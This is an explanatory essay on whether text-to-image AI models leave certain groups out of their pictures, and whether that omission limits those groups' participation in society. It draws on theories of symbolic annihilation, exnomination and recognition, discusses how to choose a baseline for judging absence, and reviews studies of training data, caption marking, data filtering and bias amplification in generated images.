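# Groups Missing from AI-Generated Images and the Effect on Their Participation in Everyday Life

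## The claim that missing images hinder participation

Text-to-image AI models turn a written description, known as a prompt, into a picture. Prompts rarely state what sort of person should appear, so the model has to supply that detail. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had ChatGPT write twenty short episodes about a judge and then draw them. None of the episodes mentioned gender or race, but ChatGPT drew all twenty judges as white men.

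Ferreira, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Australia, wrote the paper for a conference in June 2024 and posted it online in April 2025. Its broader claim is that image generators do harm when they leave out non-dominant groups "in contexts where they should be visible", because the absence can reinforce those groups' invisibility and so become "an impediment to their taking part in normal life".

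The claim has three steps. First, models omit certain groups, meaning that people who could be expected in a scene are absent or nearly absent from it. Second, this omission makes the groups less visible in society. Third, lower visibility hinders their members from participating in society. Ferreira's own evidence is a count of who appears in generated pictures, which concerns only the first step. Ferreira says only that the other two "can" happen.

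Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true. A generator might leave wheelchair users out of every street scene without changing anyone's idea of a street, since people see real streets every day. Low visibility is also not always bad for a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that labels photographs, warns that labelling people by group can make them more visible and expose them to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job.

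It is also hard to say which groups "should" appear in an image. A technology conference in Silicon Valley draws a different crowd from one in Nairobi, and Ferreira accepts that a prompt for "a technology conference" has no correct demographic mix. The complaint is that, across many images, absences follow long-standing patterns of advantage instead of occurring at random. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that no single picture can establish omission. Researchers need many pictures, and to call a group's share too low, they also need a baseline share to compare it with.

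### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves open

Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures paired with text. For one recent system, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the sources as public internet material, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It gives no breakdown of who appears in the data.

One common design is the diffusion model. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture is left. The prompt guides each removal through embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that give each word or phrase a position in an abstract space, with related meanings or uses close together. Ferreira argues that this is how associations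 in text "bleed over" into pictures, so whatever lies near "judge" in that space can influence what the judge looks like. Newer systems tie words and pictures together more tightly. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes an image generator inside the language model itself, which the company trained on how online images relate to text and to one another.

The model learns an estimate of P(picture | prompt), the probability of each picture given the words in the prompt. This estimate also governs traits that the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose that 70 of every 100 training pictures captioned "a judge" show men. A model that reproduced the training mix would draw a man about 70 times in 100. A model that leaned towards the most likely picture would draw men more often, and one that always produced the most likely picture would never draw a woman.

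Prompts leave many visual details unspecified. In "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", an example from Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran's *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), the food and the animal both depend on the culture one has in mind. "A man counting money in a car" does not specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. English also lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, but a photograph of the boss will usually suggest one. When a prompt omits a detail, Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data. They suggest ways to keep a picture vague, such as using stick figures or people who face away from the viewer, but an ordinary photograph will show a person with a particular appearance.

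A model's default is the kind of person it depicts when the prompt doesn't specify one. The simplest way to find the default is to use neutral prompts, which name no demographic trait, such as "a judge" or "a person".

A language model may fill the gap by determining who is in the scene before the image model starts drawing. In Ferreira's study, ChatGPT rewrote each episode as a new prompt and then passed it to a separate image model, DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt as it produces the image. The default therefore depends on the whole product, and it can change when the developer updates any part of it.

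### Marked and unmarked traits

A social trait is marked when people in a given setting find it noteworthy and mention it, and unmarked when they treat it as normal and don't. Similarly, a café menu usually puts a leaf beside the vegetarian dishes and nothing beside the others, but in a vegetarian restaurant the leaf would be pointless. People say "male nurse" and "woman pilot", but seldom "male pilot". In Ferreira's example, nobody remarks on the race and gender of a white man in a professional setting, but people do remark on these traits when the professional is a woman or a person of colour.

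The idea leads to a prediction about when groups will appear. The abstract of a July 2026 philosophy talk, in the programme of the AAP 2026 Conference (2026), states it most plainly: generative systems over-represent dominant groups when a prompt contains no marked feature, and non-dominant groups when it does. A cultural festival or a hospital ward may be a marked context, meaning one associated with a particular group. If the prediction is right, overall totals can mislead, because a group could make up a fair share of everything a model produces and still be missing from its images of offices, kitchens and bus stops.

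Omission is a different fault from stereotyping, though one system can easily have both. Stereotyping puts a group in the picture and gives it a fixed, over-general character. Katzman and colleagues cite labelling software that tags female doctors as nurses. Their examples of erasing a group include software that fails to apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs. A critic can point at a stereotype in a single image. An omission only shows up across a whole set, and Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give this as a reason why erasure is especially hard to identify: often there is no depiction to examine. (Erasure is the stronger term. It covers omission, or the replacement of a group's distinctive features, that someone judges harmful against a stated alternative; exnomination, Roland Barthes's word, is the dominant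 group's side of the same matter, its habit of going unnamed and so passing for humanity in general.)

### From representational harm to participation

Researchers usually classify omission as a representational harm. Corvi and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work, say this harm occurs when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Allocational harm is the denial of something tangible, such as a job or a loan. Ferreira claims that a representational harm, being missing from images, hinders people's participation, which is close to an allocational harm. Much of the difficulty in assessing the claim comes from this link between the two kinds of harm.

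Corvi and colleagues draw a distinction that helps in assessing this claim, although they developed it for systems that write text. They borrow from speech act theory, which separates what a speaker does in saying something from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is its effect. Corvi and colleagues likewise separate a system's behaviour from its impact on the world, and they argue that some of the impact is immediate. An output that reproduces a harmful ranking of social groups entrenches that ranking at the moment of generation, while changes in what people believe or feel may come then or later. On this view, a generator can do representational harm before anyone has measured its effect on viewers. One can accept this and still doubt that missing images hinder participation, because that claim concerns what later happens in people's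 lives and needs further evidence.

"Normal life" is too loose a phrase to test. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) uses a more exact term, participation, which it defines as "involvement in a life situation". CDC's *The ICF* (2024), an overview, lists areas of participation including learning, communication, domestic life, relationships, and community, social and civic life. The ICF also treats a person's surroundings, including products, technology and other people's attitudes, as barriers or facilitators. As an illustration, the overview compares two men with spinal cord injuries. Barriers in buildings and public transport keep one of them from working and travelling. The other has suitable products and buildings, and support from his family and the education system, and has no problems with employment, sport or leisure.

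The ICF also distinguishes capacity, what someone can do in a standard environment, from performance, what they do in their usual environment. The gap between the two reflects the effect of the usual environment. In these terms, the claim is that generated images have become part of that environment and lower performance without changing capacity.

The ICF's definition of participation concerns health, and the CDC states that restrictions due to racial prejudice fall outside its scope, which would exclude many of the groups at issue. In rehabilitation research, *Participation and social participation* argues that the definition does not capture involvement in society well enough. A broader working definition avoids both problems: taking part in work, education, public affairs and social life, and using the tools that other people use.

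### Four routes from a missing image to a narrower life

The most familiar explanation is that missing images change how other people treat the missing group. Someone who sees many generated images of judges, none of them women, may come to expect judges to be men, and may then treat a female judge as an oddity or overlook women for the post. Katzman and colleagues describe the step from images to beliefs when they argue that the outputs of computer vision systems can affect what people believe about social groups, and through that the groups' standing. The step from beliefs to treatment needs its own evidence, because people hold many expectations that they never act on.

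Members of the omitted group also see the images and may notice that people like them are missing. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of people's experiences with the image generator Stable Diffusion, is named for this reaction. A student who finds nobody like herself in pictures of laboratories may decide that science is for others and never apply, even if the pictures haven't changed any employer's or teacher's views.

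Missing images could also hinder participation less directly, through product design. Scissors and school desks suit right-handed people because their makers had a right-handed user in mind. If a design team fills its mock-ups and user profiles with generated people, and none of them uses a wheelchair, the team may not notice that its ticket machine is too high for wheelchair users. This is plausible, but building codes, customer complaints and tests with real users also influence designers.

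The last route concerns the person using the image generator. *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses the term quality-of-service harm for cases where developers optimise a system for one group and it works poorly for others. A teacher who wears a hijab and wants a picture of someone like herself at a whiteboard may need six attempts where a colleague needs one. She might only have to add a few words to the prompt, or, if those words keep having no effect, she might be unable to use the tool. This route does not require the step about social visibility, because using common tools is already part of participation, whether or not anyone else sees the failed pictures.

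### Which studies can test which step

Because the links differ in kind, no single type of study covers them all.

| Link in the argument | Studies that can test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Models omit groups | Audits, which generate many images from set prompts and count who appears | Whether anyone sees the images or reacts to them |
| Omission has a cause in the data or the model | Analyses of training pictures, captions and embeddings | How later changes to the product alter the result |
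| Omission changes viewers' beliefs | Experiments that assign people at random to different sets of images | Whether the change lasts, and whether people act on it |
| Omission weakens belonging | Interviews and case reports; experiments with members of the group | From interviews, how common the reaction is; from experiments, how long it lasts |
| Beliefs or belonging affect participation | Studies of applications, enrolment and career choice | Whether generated images matter as much as teachers, films or advertisements |
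| Products or tools fit omitted people badly | Studies of design teams; trials in which different users attempt the same task | How much of everyday life the failure touches |

Outside researchers have to do most of the auditing of who appears in AI-generated images. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports how often prompts written to provoke sexual, hateful, violent or other forbidden images got past its safeguards, but it reports no test of who appears when a prompt doesn't specify whom to show.

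Researchers can also gather evidence when a developer changes a model so that a missing group appears, by comparing outputs and reactions before and after the change. That comparison would not show whether participation changed unless someone followed members of the group for months or years to see whether more of them applied, enrolled or joined in.

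## Theories of why absence matters

The idea that a group suffers when pictures leave it out is about fifty years older than image generators. It began in research on American television. Later writers have based it on quite different premises, so each version needs different evidence to support it.

### Symbolic annihilation

George Gerbner, an American communications researcher, wrote about "symbolic annihilation" in 1972, in a chapter on television violence for the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior. The encyclopedia entry *Symbolic annihilation* quotes a 1976 line by Gerbner and Larry Gross: "Representation in the fictional world signifies social existence; absence means symbolic annihilation." Their idea is that viewers learn from fiction which kinds of people society values, and that when a group never appears, its members and everyone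 else learn that society does not value it. For example, viewers could tell that the television family of the 1950s, with two children and a suburban house, was the approved kind of household, even though it was not the most common kind.

In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media*, turned this into an argument about women and paid work. It has four steps:

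1. Broadcasters want large audiences, so they make programmes that fit the values most people already hold. Tuchman calls this the reflection hypothesis.
2. Values change more slowly than people's lives, so the programmes lag behind.
3. Children imitate people they watch, even when nobody rewards them for it.
4. Girls who see few women on television, and hardly any with jobs, will therefore expect less from work themselves.

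The studies that Tuchman collected left little doubt that women were underrepresented on American television. From 1954 to 1975, programmes other than soap operas showed about two men for every woman. Women were then 51% of the population and more than 40% of the labour force.

The prediction about work was less successful. Tuchman expected television to hold back women's employment, but reported in the same chapter that women were entering the labour force faster than demographers had forecast. She considered whether the media had no effect on what women did, but rejected the idea because it "flies in the face of every existing theory about the mass media", which is an appeal to theory rather than evidence. A better defence is that women might have found work even faster, or found better jobs, if television had shown more of them working. This could well be true, but it makes the prediction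 very hard to refute.

Tuchman had stronger evidence about beliefs. In an experiment by Miller and Reeves, children who watched programmes about female police officers were more likely to say that women could be police officers. Another researcher interviewed children aged three to six and found that 76% of heavy television viewers chose a career stereotyped for their sex, compared with 50% of moderate viewers. This comparison can't show that television caused the difference.

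Later scholars have been less enthusiastic about Tuchman's theory. Rosalind Gill, in *Gender*, remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of analyses from this period, including Tuchman's. Kitch (1997) describes how most histories of women in the media from those years treated cultural imagery as a mirror of women's real lives. That view is awkward for Tuchman's theory, which requires television to influence society as well as reflect it. If television only reflects society, then women's absence from it is a symptom of their low standing, and adding women to the screen would change little. Tuchman also counts trivialising and condemning women as forms of annihilation, so much of her evidence concerns how women were portrayed rather than whether they were omitted.

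Tuchman's lag applies easily to image generators, since a model trained on old photographs may go on drawing the workforce of ten years ago. Other parts of the argument fit badly because television sent one message to all social classes at once, and viewers couldn't reply. A generator makes a separate picture for each request, and a user who dislikes the result can ask for another. Symbolic annihilation therefore predicts harm mainly where many people see pictures with the same gap, for instance because publishers and advertisers all rely on the same few models.

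### Exnomination, or being the norm

The French critic Roland Barthes wrote about the group that is always present. In *Mythologies* he argued that the French bourgeoisie had stopped naming itself as a class. Its cooking, weddings and theatre passed for French ones, or simply human ones, so critics had nothing distinctly bourgeois to identify. The film scholar Richard Dyer later made a similar argument about whiteness, saying that white people in the West tend to experience being white as the human condition rather than as a race. Ferreira and colleagues had already used the idea in a study of religious figures drawn by the image generator DALL-E mini.

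In practical terms, the argument is that people design products and institutions for whoever counts as normal, as they do with right-handed scissors. In Dyer's example, manufacturers developed film stock, cameras and lighting with the white face as their reference, and people then assumed the results were inherent to photography. Similarly, many Western countries have public holidays for Christian feasts, so Hindu and Muslim employees have to use their leave to celebrate their own festivals.

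If generated pictures help determine who counts as normal, leaving a group out of them can harm its members even when nobody dislikes them and they never see a generated picture. This prediction differs from Tuchman's. Researchers would look for this harm in products, software and office rules, and surveys of viewers' attitudes could miss it entirely.

The doubtful premise is that generated pictures strengthen norms. Film stock and public holidays show that a norm can exclude people, but they took their present form long before image generators existed, so they don't support this premise. The social philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work suggests how pictures might strengthen a norm. People judge what is appropriate partly by what they commonly see, and if nobody challenges a common sight, their idea of how things ought to be drifts towards it. Twenty white male judges in twenty pictures could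 have this effect if such pictures were common enough, though the judges people see in films, in newspapers and in court would also influence their expectations.

### Recognition and standing as a peer

Not every absence is unjust; a shortage of left-handed people in pictures of bakeries wrongs nobody. Symbolic annihilation and exnomination explain how an absence might do damage, but not how to tell which absences matter. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser offers a rule for this, and *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) applies it to AI.

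Fraser holds that a society is just only if its arrangements let all adults interact as peers. She calls this parity of participation, and it has two conditions. People need enough material resources to deal with others as equals, and institutions must not follow norms that systematically devalue some kinds of people. Having money doesn't guarantee the second. In one of Fraser's examples, a Black Wall Street banker has trouble getting a taxi to stop.

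Fraser describes two ways norms can lower a group's standing. They can burden its members with too much difference, or they can fail to acknowledge what is distinctive about them. Both can happen in generated images. Images that show a group only at cultural festivals burden it with too much difference. Engelmann and Susser distinguish two forms of omission that correspond to the second failing. A system can leave a group out entirely, or it can show the group with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. They use the word "erasure" only for the latter.

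The second form is easy to miss because the picture does contain people who fit the description. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study in which people from the Global South searched for failures in image generators, found many examples. The most frequent failure was drawing culturally significant objects incorrectly, and models replaced regional concepts with the nearest Western equivalent. The dominant group is not always Western. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, noted that "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. The study classifies this as stereotyping, but it also leaves out brides from Karnataka.

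Engelmann and Susser propose asking whether an output helps or hinders parity of participation, and give three reasons not to ask only whether it is accurate. First, an accurate picture can help keep an unjust situation going, as when an image search for "doctors" returns mostly men because most doctors are men. Second, someone has to decide what counts as an accurate picture of a group, and the group's own members may disagree. Third, groups change and overlap, so a fixed target can lock in one faction's idea of the group. The participation test also separates valid complaints from invalid ones. Under it, white supremacists who feel diminished by living alongside other races have no claim to redress, because meeting their demand would lower other people's standing.

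To count against omission, this argument also needs the premise that the defaults of widely used generators create or sustain a norm that lowers a group's standing. Engelmann and Susser say only that there is prima facie reason to worry, and that an inaccurate depiction is unjust if someone can reasonably show that it impedes parity. One of Fraser's clearest examples is a marriage law whose terms exclude same-sex couples, whereas a picture of a conference can exclude people only through its effect on those who see it or design things with it.

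Participation in Fraser's sense also requires more than the ICF's "involvement in a life situation". Suppose a woman attends a technology conference and everyone she meets asks her for more coffee. She is involved in the event, but not as a peer, and counts of attendance or job applications would not show this. If "participating as an equal" already includes appearing in society's pictures, though, then omission hinders participation by definition, and no study could find otherwise. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to describe the lost standing separately from the missing pictures, for example by recording who gets interrupted or whose questions the panel takes. Fraser herself denies that any metric can calculate parity and wants people to argue about it in public, but they can still use evidence when they do.

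In *How AI Hype Helps Render Women Invisible*, Stamboliev (2026) uses Hannah Arendt's distinction between power and violence to argue that AI images damage the conditions under which women take part in democratic life. For Arendt, power arises when people act together in public and share a political life, while violence isolates and silences people and so destroys their capacity to act. Stamboliev considers AI images a form of structural violence because they either replace women with synthetic versions or make them disappear. If so, one would expect women to speak, organise or stand for office less where these images spread.

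Stamboliev argues for this from concepts and cases, without measuring women's participation. In the main case, from early 2026, people used Grok, an image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of women and children without their consent. This could well frighten women out of public debate, but by exposing them rather than leaving them out of images. The visibility Arendt cares about is that of people acting where others can see them, and a generated picture of a woman at a lectern doesn't show a real person speaking. Adding more generated women to pictures might therefore do nothing for power in Arendt's sense.

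### A definition of erasure in six parts

All these arguments depend on being able to say that something is missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set out what such a judgement requires. They wrote for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text, and they ask anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things:

- the **target**, meaning who or what the system erases;
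- the **object of analysis**, meaning the output or behaviour in which one looks for the erasure;
- the **background conditions**, which are social or historical patterns that the system ought not to repeat;
- the **base knowledge** that the output ought to reflect;
- an **alternative** output that reflects this knowledge and does less to repeat the bad pattern;
- the **de-emphasis**, which is the way the actual output plays down the target compared with the alternative.

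One worked example is a computer-written news summary that ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." The alternative is a sentence saying that police officers shot and killed him. The target is the officers' role, which the original wording obscures. The background condition is a history of news reports that play down police violence. The base knowledge is the article itself, which must mention the police for the summary to erase them.

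Suppose an image generator produces forty pictures for the prompt "a technology conference", each with one main speaker, and none of those speakers is Black.

The target here is Black people who work in technology. It could equally be women, wheelchair users or the African technology industry, and each would need its own analysis.

The object of analysis is the set of forty pictures. A critic would find it much harder to make the case from a single picture.

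Ferreira names historical exclusion and continuing discrimination as reasons why women and minorities are scarce in technology. The tendency to associate technology with California may also contribute.

The trouble starts with the base knowledge, because a three-word prompt, unlike a news article, contains almost no definite facts. The pictures should presumably reflect what people know about technology conferences in general, including that they take place in Nairobi and Lagos as well as San Francisco. Liu and colleagues warn that when the base knowledge is this broad, several alternatives may compete and critics tend to leave their standard vague.

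One alternative is forty conference pictures with the same mix of people in each. Another is a set that varies by place, with some halls mostly Black and others mostly white or Asian. The second fits the base knowledge better, since the mix at real conferences varies. An alternative also has to be a believable picture of the scene. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which tested ways to diversify generated images, found that they often gave implausible results when a prompt specified a historical or cultural setting.

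*De-emphasis.* Against either alternative, it is total absence from the speaker's role.

Given these choices, the forty pictures are a case of erasure. The case is weaker if the prompt means a conference in one Californian suburb, but anyone who reads it that way must explain why. The amount of detail in the prompt matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to look for cases where one output is enough to show erasure, and a picture of an entirely white crowd would be enough if the prompt were "a technology conference in Nairobi".

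### Missing compared with what?

The hardest objection starts from Ferreira's concession that a generic prompt has no correct mix of people. If the prompt is "a technology conference", with no place or date, there is no expected number of Black, female or disabled people, and so no shortfall.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing prompts that do have a standard. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses surnames, places and jobs for which the US census records the racial mix. It compares the mixes by total variation distance:

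D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the images and qᵢ is its share in the census. D is 0 when the two mixes match and 1 when they don't overlap. The model closest to the census, Flux Schnell, averaged 0.310, so about 31 pictures in every 100 would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. Imagen-4 Fast averaged 0.312. Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for surnames and places where that share was above 40%.

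That is good evidence of omission relative to the United States, but it gives no reason why a generator with users in many countries should match the US census. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of countries missing from text, which compared a model's output with the number of English speakers in each country rather than with the countries the model's users come from. Matching can also reproduce an inequality. For one prompt in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, the low shares of Black and Hispanic people mirrored their low shares in the technology field. The model did well on that prompt by the census standard but may not have by Fraser's.

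Another option is to have someone choose the mix rather than look for the right one. In the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user sets a target, such as equal shares for each skin tone, a region's actual mix, or a mix of their own. A language model then rewrites a prompt such as "a doctor" into versions that specify light, medium and dark skin to meet that target. This makes the baseline explicit, but it leaves the decision to the person making the picture, who may have little in common with the people missing from it.

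*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator of the same name, gives the percentage of prompts whose outputs all showed people of the same perceived age, gender or skin tone. This measure doesn't require choosing a target demographic mix, because if every picture of a doctor shows a man, something has gone wrong whatever the true share of male doctors. But it covers only those three traits, so a generator could score well and still never show a person in a wheelchair.

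Ferreira's own reply is that the injustice lies in the pattern across many pictures. This reply is stronger than it may look, because one can often show that a group is missing without knowing its correct share. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of speakers are Black at a conference in Silicon Valley and 95% at one in Nairobi. People may disagree about how often a generator should show each place when the prompt doesn't specify a location. If nine pictures in ten should show Silicon Valley, the expected share of Black speakers is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 12%. With equal weights it is 49%. No weighting brings it below 3%, so a generator whose share is below 3% shows too few Black speakers under any weighting.

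If each picture were an independent draw and the generator showed a Black speaker 12% of the time, the chance of seeing none in forty pictures would be 0.88⁴⁰, or about 0.6%. At 3%, the chance would be about 30%, so seeing none in forty would not rule out the purely Californian reading. Seeing none in two hundred would, because the chance of that at 3% is about 0.2%. However, the pictures may not be independent draws. Ferreira requested them in batches of ten and noticed that ChatGPT's demographic balance worsened as a task went on within one conversation.

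The reply therefore works when a group is almost entirely absent, but much less well when the shortfall is moderate. If the generator showed Black speakers 10% of the time, whether that was too few would depend entirely on the weights, and the objection would stand. Ferreira is not quite consistent about this. The study picked its occupations by comparing earlier outputs with US labour statistics, and it criticises ChatGPT for writing stories with far more non-white and female pastors than the United States has, even though "a pastor", like "a technology conference", does not name a country.

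Underrepresentation on every baseline isn't an injustice by itself. A generator that never drew a bald speaker would underrepresent bald people by the same measures, but few people would call that unjust. Whether a gap is unjust depends on the history behind it, which is why Liu and colleagues insist on naming the background conditions. That history is easy to supply for race and gender in technology, but a critic may have to do more work for other groups.

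The pattern also has to reach people before it can hinder their participation. An auditor who generates two hundred images of conferences can see the pattern, but someone who generates one for a slide sees a hall full of people and notices nothing wrong.

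## Studies of training data and models: how a group goes missing

Ferreira suggests that training data could lead to a group's omission by containing too few pictures of the group or by showing it mostly in marked contexts. Developers also filter the data, decide how the model samples from what it has learned, and tune the model to users' preferences, and any of these steps can change who appears.

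Most of the evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their training images came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge lists of links to online images with their captions, so researchers can compare the training images with the ones the models generate.

### Too few pictures

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to find the people in a LAION collection of about 400 million pictures and label their perceived gender and race. Of nearly 200 million people, the software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the people received no race label, so White people were a majority of those who did. The counts for smaller groups are rough, because even human annotators often disagreed about who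 looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

The same study gives some support to the idea about marked contexts. The most distinctive topics included ageing, pregnancy and flowers for White people; weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men; and markets and food for Southeast Asian people. Middle Eastern people also appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the data would predict. These are relative associations, though, so a group with a distinctive topic may still have many ordinary pictures.

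Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such patterns reach the output. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the training pictures with women's share of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. A straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between words, which is good evidence that the data influence which roles the model gives to women. It is little evidence of whether the model shows women often enough overall, because a model that drew women 20 percentage points too rarely for every word would fit a line equally well. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions accompanied pictures of non-white people.

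Scarcity alone should make a group rare in the output, but not absent. Something else has to push its share towards zero.

### Captions that mention only what stands out

A model learns to draw "a doctor" largely from pictures captioned "doctor", which may show a different mix of people than the full set of pictures of doctors in its training data.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, studied COCO, a collection of photographs that paid workers had described in their own words. The workers mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

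*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared descriptions of 1,014 photographs in Dutch, German and English. The Dutch and German writers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with another person in the picture, and the English writers did the same with just five exceptions. Writers often mentioned ethnicity when people wore traditional dress, including Scotsmen in kilts. Writers also differ in what they consider too ordinary to mention. In earlier work that van Miltenburg and colleagues cite, Japanese workers who described mostly Western photographs often used words like "foreign" and "overseas".

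These studies show that people mention race more often for some groups than for others, but they don't show that this makes any group disappear from generated images. Captions mention race for only 0.54% of the Black people in COCO, so leaving those captions out would hardly change the racial mix in the rest. Paid workers wrote the COCO captions, and captions on the web may differ, but the COCO figures give little reason to think that mentioning race has a large effect by itself.

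The evidence is much stronger for gender. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined LAION captions that mention any of 62 occupations and found that 59.5% also indicate gender. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women made up 25% of the engineers overall, but only 10% of the engineers whose captions gave no gender.

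Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of doctors, 200 of which show women. If 150 of those 200 are captioned "female doctor" and all the other photographs are captioned "doctor", then only 50 of the 850 photographs captioned "doctor" show women. Women are 20% of the doctors in the data but 5.9% of those captioned "doctor", even though no photographs have been removed.

These invented numbers are somewhat extreme. With the marking rates that Seshadri and colleagues found for mechanics, the plain captions would cover 64 women and 560 men, so women's share would be about 10%. In a real model, pictures captioned "female doctor" probably also have some influence on what the model draws for "doctor", because the two captions share a word. That would weaken the effect.

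### Filters that remove some groups' pictures

People who build training sets usually collect billions of pictures from the web and then throw most of them away. They often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, and keep only the pairs that score above a threshold.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public collection that researchers use to compare filtering methods, and kept the best-matching 30%. They ran face-analysis software on a sample of the pictures and found 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Women's share of the faces fell only from about 41% to 38%.

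The filter removed some groups more often than others. It discarded captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" at higher rates than captions with other identity words. It kept fewer pictures of older women than of older men, but among children and teenagers it kept more pictures of girls than of boys. About 48% of English captions survived, compared with 30% overall, and the filter kept a smaller share of data from non-Western websites than from Western ones. Contrary to expectation, it kept pictures of Black people most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian people. Hong and colleagues caution that a low survival rate doesn't prove that the filter responds to the group itself, since some websites may write better captions.

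A filter can also change where a group appears without much changing how often it appears overall. Captions containing "technology" or "career" were kept more often when they also had words for men than when they had words for women. The opposite was true of "queen" and "valentines". Such filtering could reduce the number of pictures of women at work while leaving plenty of women elsewhere in the data.

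Some developers also filter for beauty. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a model that estimates how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that LAION had selected using this model. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.2 billion of these pictures and compared the captions of those above and below a score of 6.5, which researchers often treat as the threshold for high quality. Captions of pictures above 6.5 mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. In this high-scoring set, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay", 9 contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

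This filter therefore has the opposite effect on women from CLIP filtering. It may not help them appear as judges or engineers, though, because the extra pictures may be portraits that people find pretty. The predictor learned from the ratings of a narrow group of people, mainly users of an English-language photography website and AI enthusiasts. The ratings in one of its three training sets came from just 18 volunteers.

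Taylor and colleagues point out that captions may not mention that someone is white, so the audit's search for words such as "European" or "Caucasian" would miss most of the white people in the data. Captions with those words did worse than captions that mentioned Asian or African people, but this does not necessarily mean that the predictor disfavours white people.

### Sampling, and the paradox of amplification

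The sampling method determines how closely the output follows the frequencies the model has learned. Many generators have a "guidance" setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces their variety, which can make a rare group even rarer.

In the invented example, 50 women and 800 men appear under the plain caption "doctor", so the odds of getting a woman are 1 to 16. If the sampler squares the odds, they become 1 to 256, and women fall from 5.9% to about 0.4% of the images generated. Roughly two out of three batches of 100 images would contain no women. Squaring is only an illustration, and none of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of a real sampler on who appears.

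The example also shows why it is hard to find the cause from the output. Suppose no caption had marked gender, so that the plain captions covered all 200 women and 800 men. The sampler would square the odds of 1 to 4, giving 1 to 16, or 5.9% women. Marked captions produce the same share even if the sampler leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who knew only that women were 20% of the data and 5.9% of the output could not tell whether the captions or the sampler had caused the drop.

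Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output is more lopsided than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues measured it for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women are 25% of the engineers in the data and 10% of those in the output, then A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The measure works in both directions, so it also rises when a mostly female occupation becomes more female.

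For each occupation, the researchers generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". They then changed which training pictures they used for comparison, and later used the training captions as prompts. The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are below.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, against all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
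| Short prompts, against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, against the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, against similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing training captions with prompts that differed in meaning and in whether they indicated gender. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or a charity, while the model generated heads of state from a short prompt for "a president". The figure of 2.05 is the closest measure here of how much training and sampling add to the skew when captions and prompts use the same words and don't indicate gender. It is small, although these averages leave out occupations where the skew changed direction.

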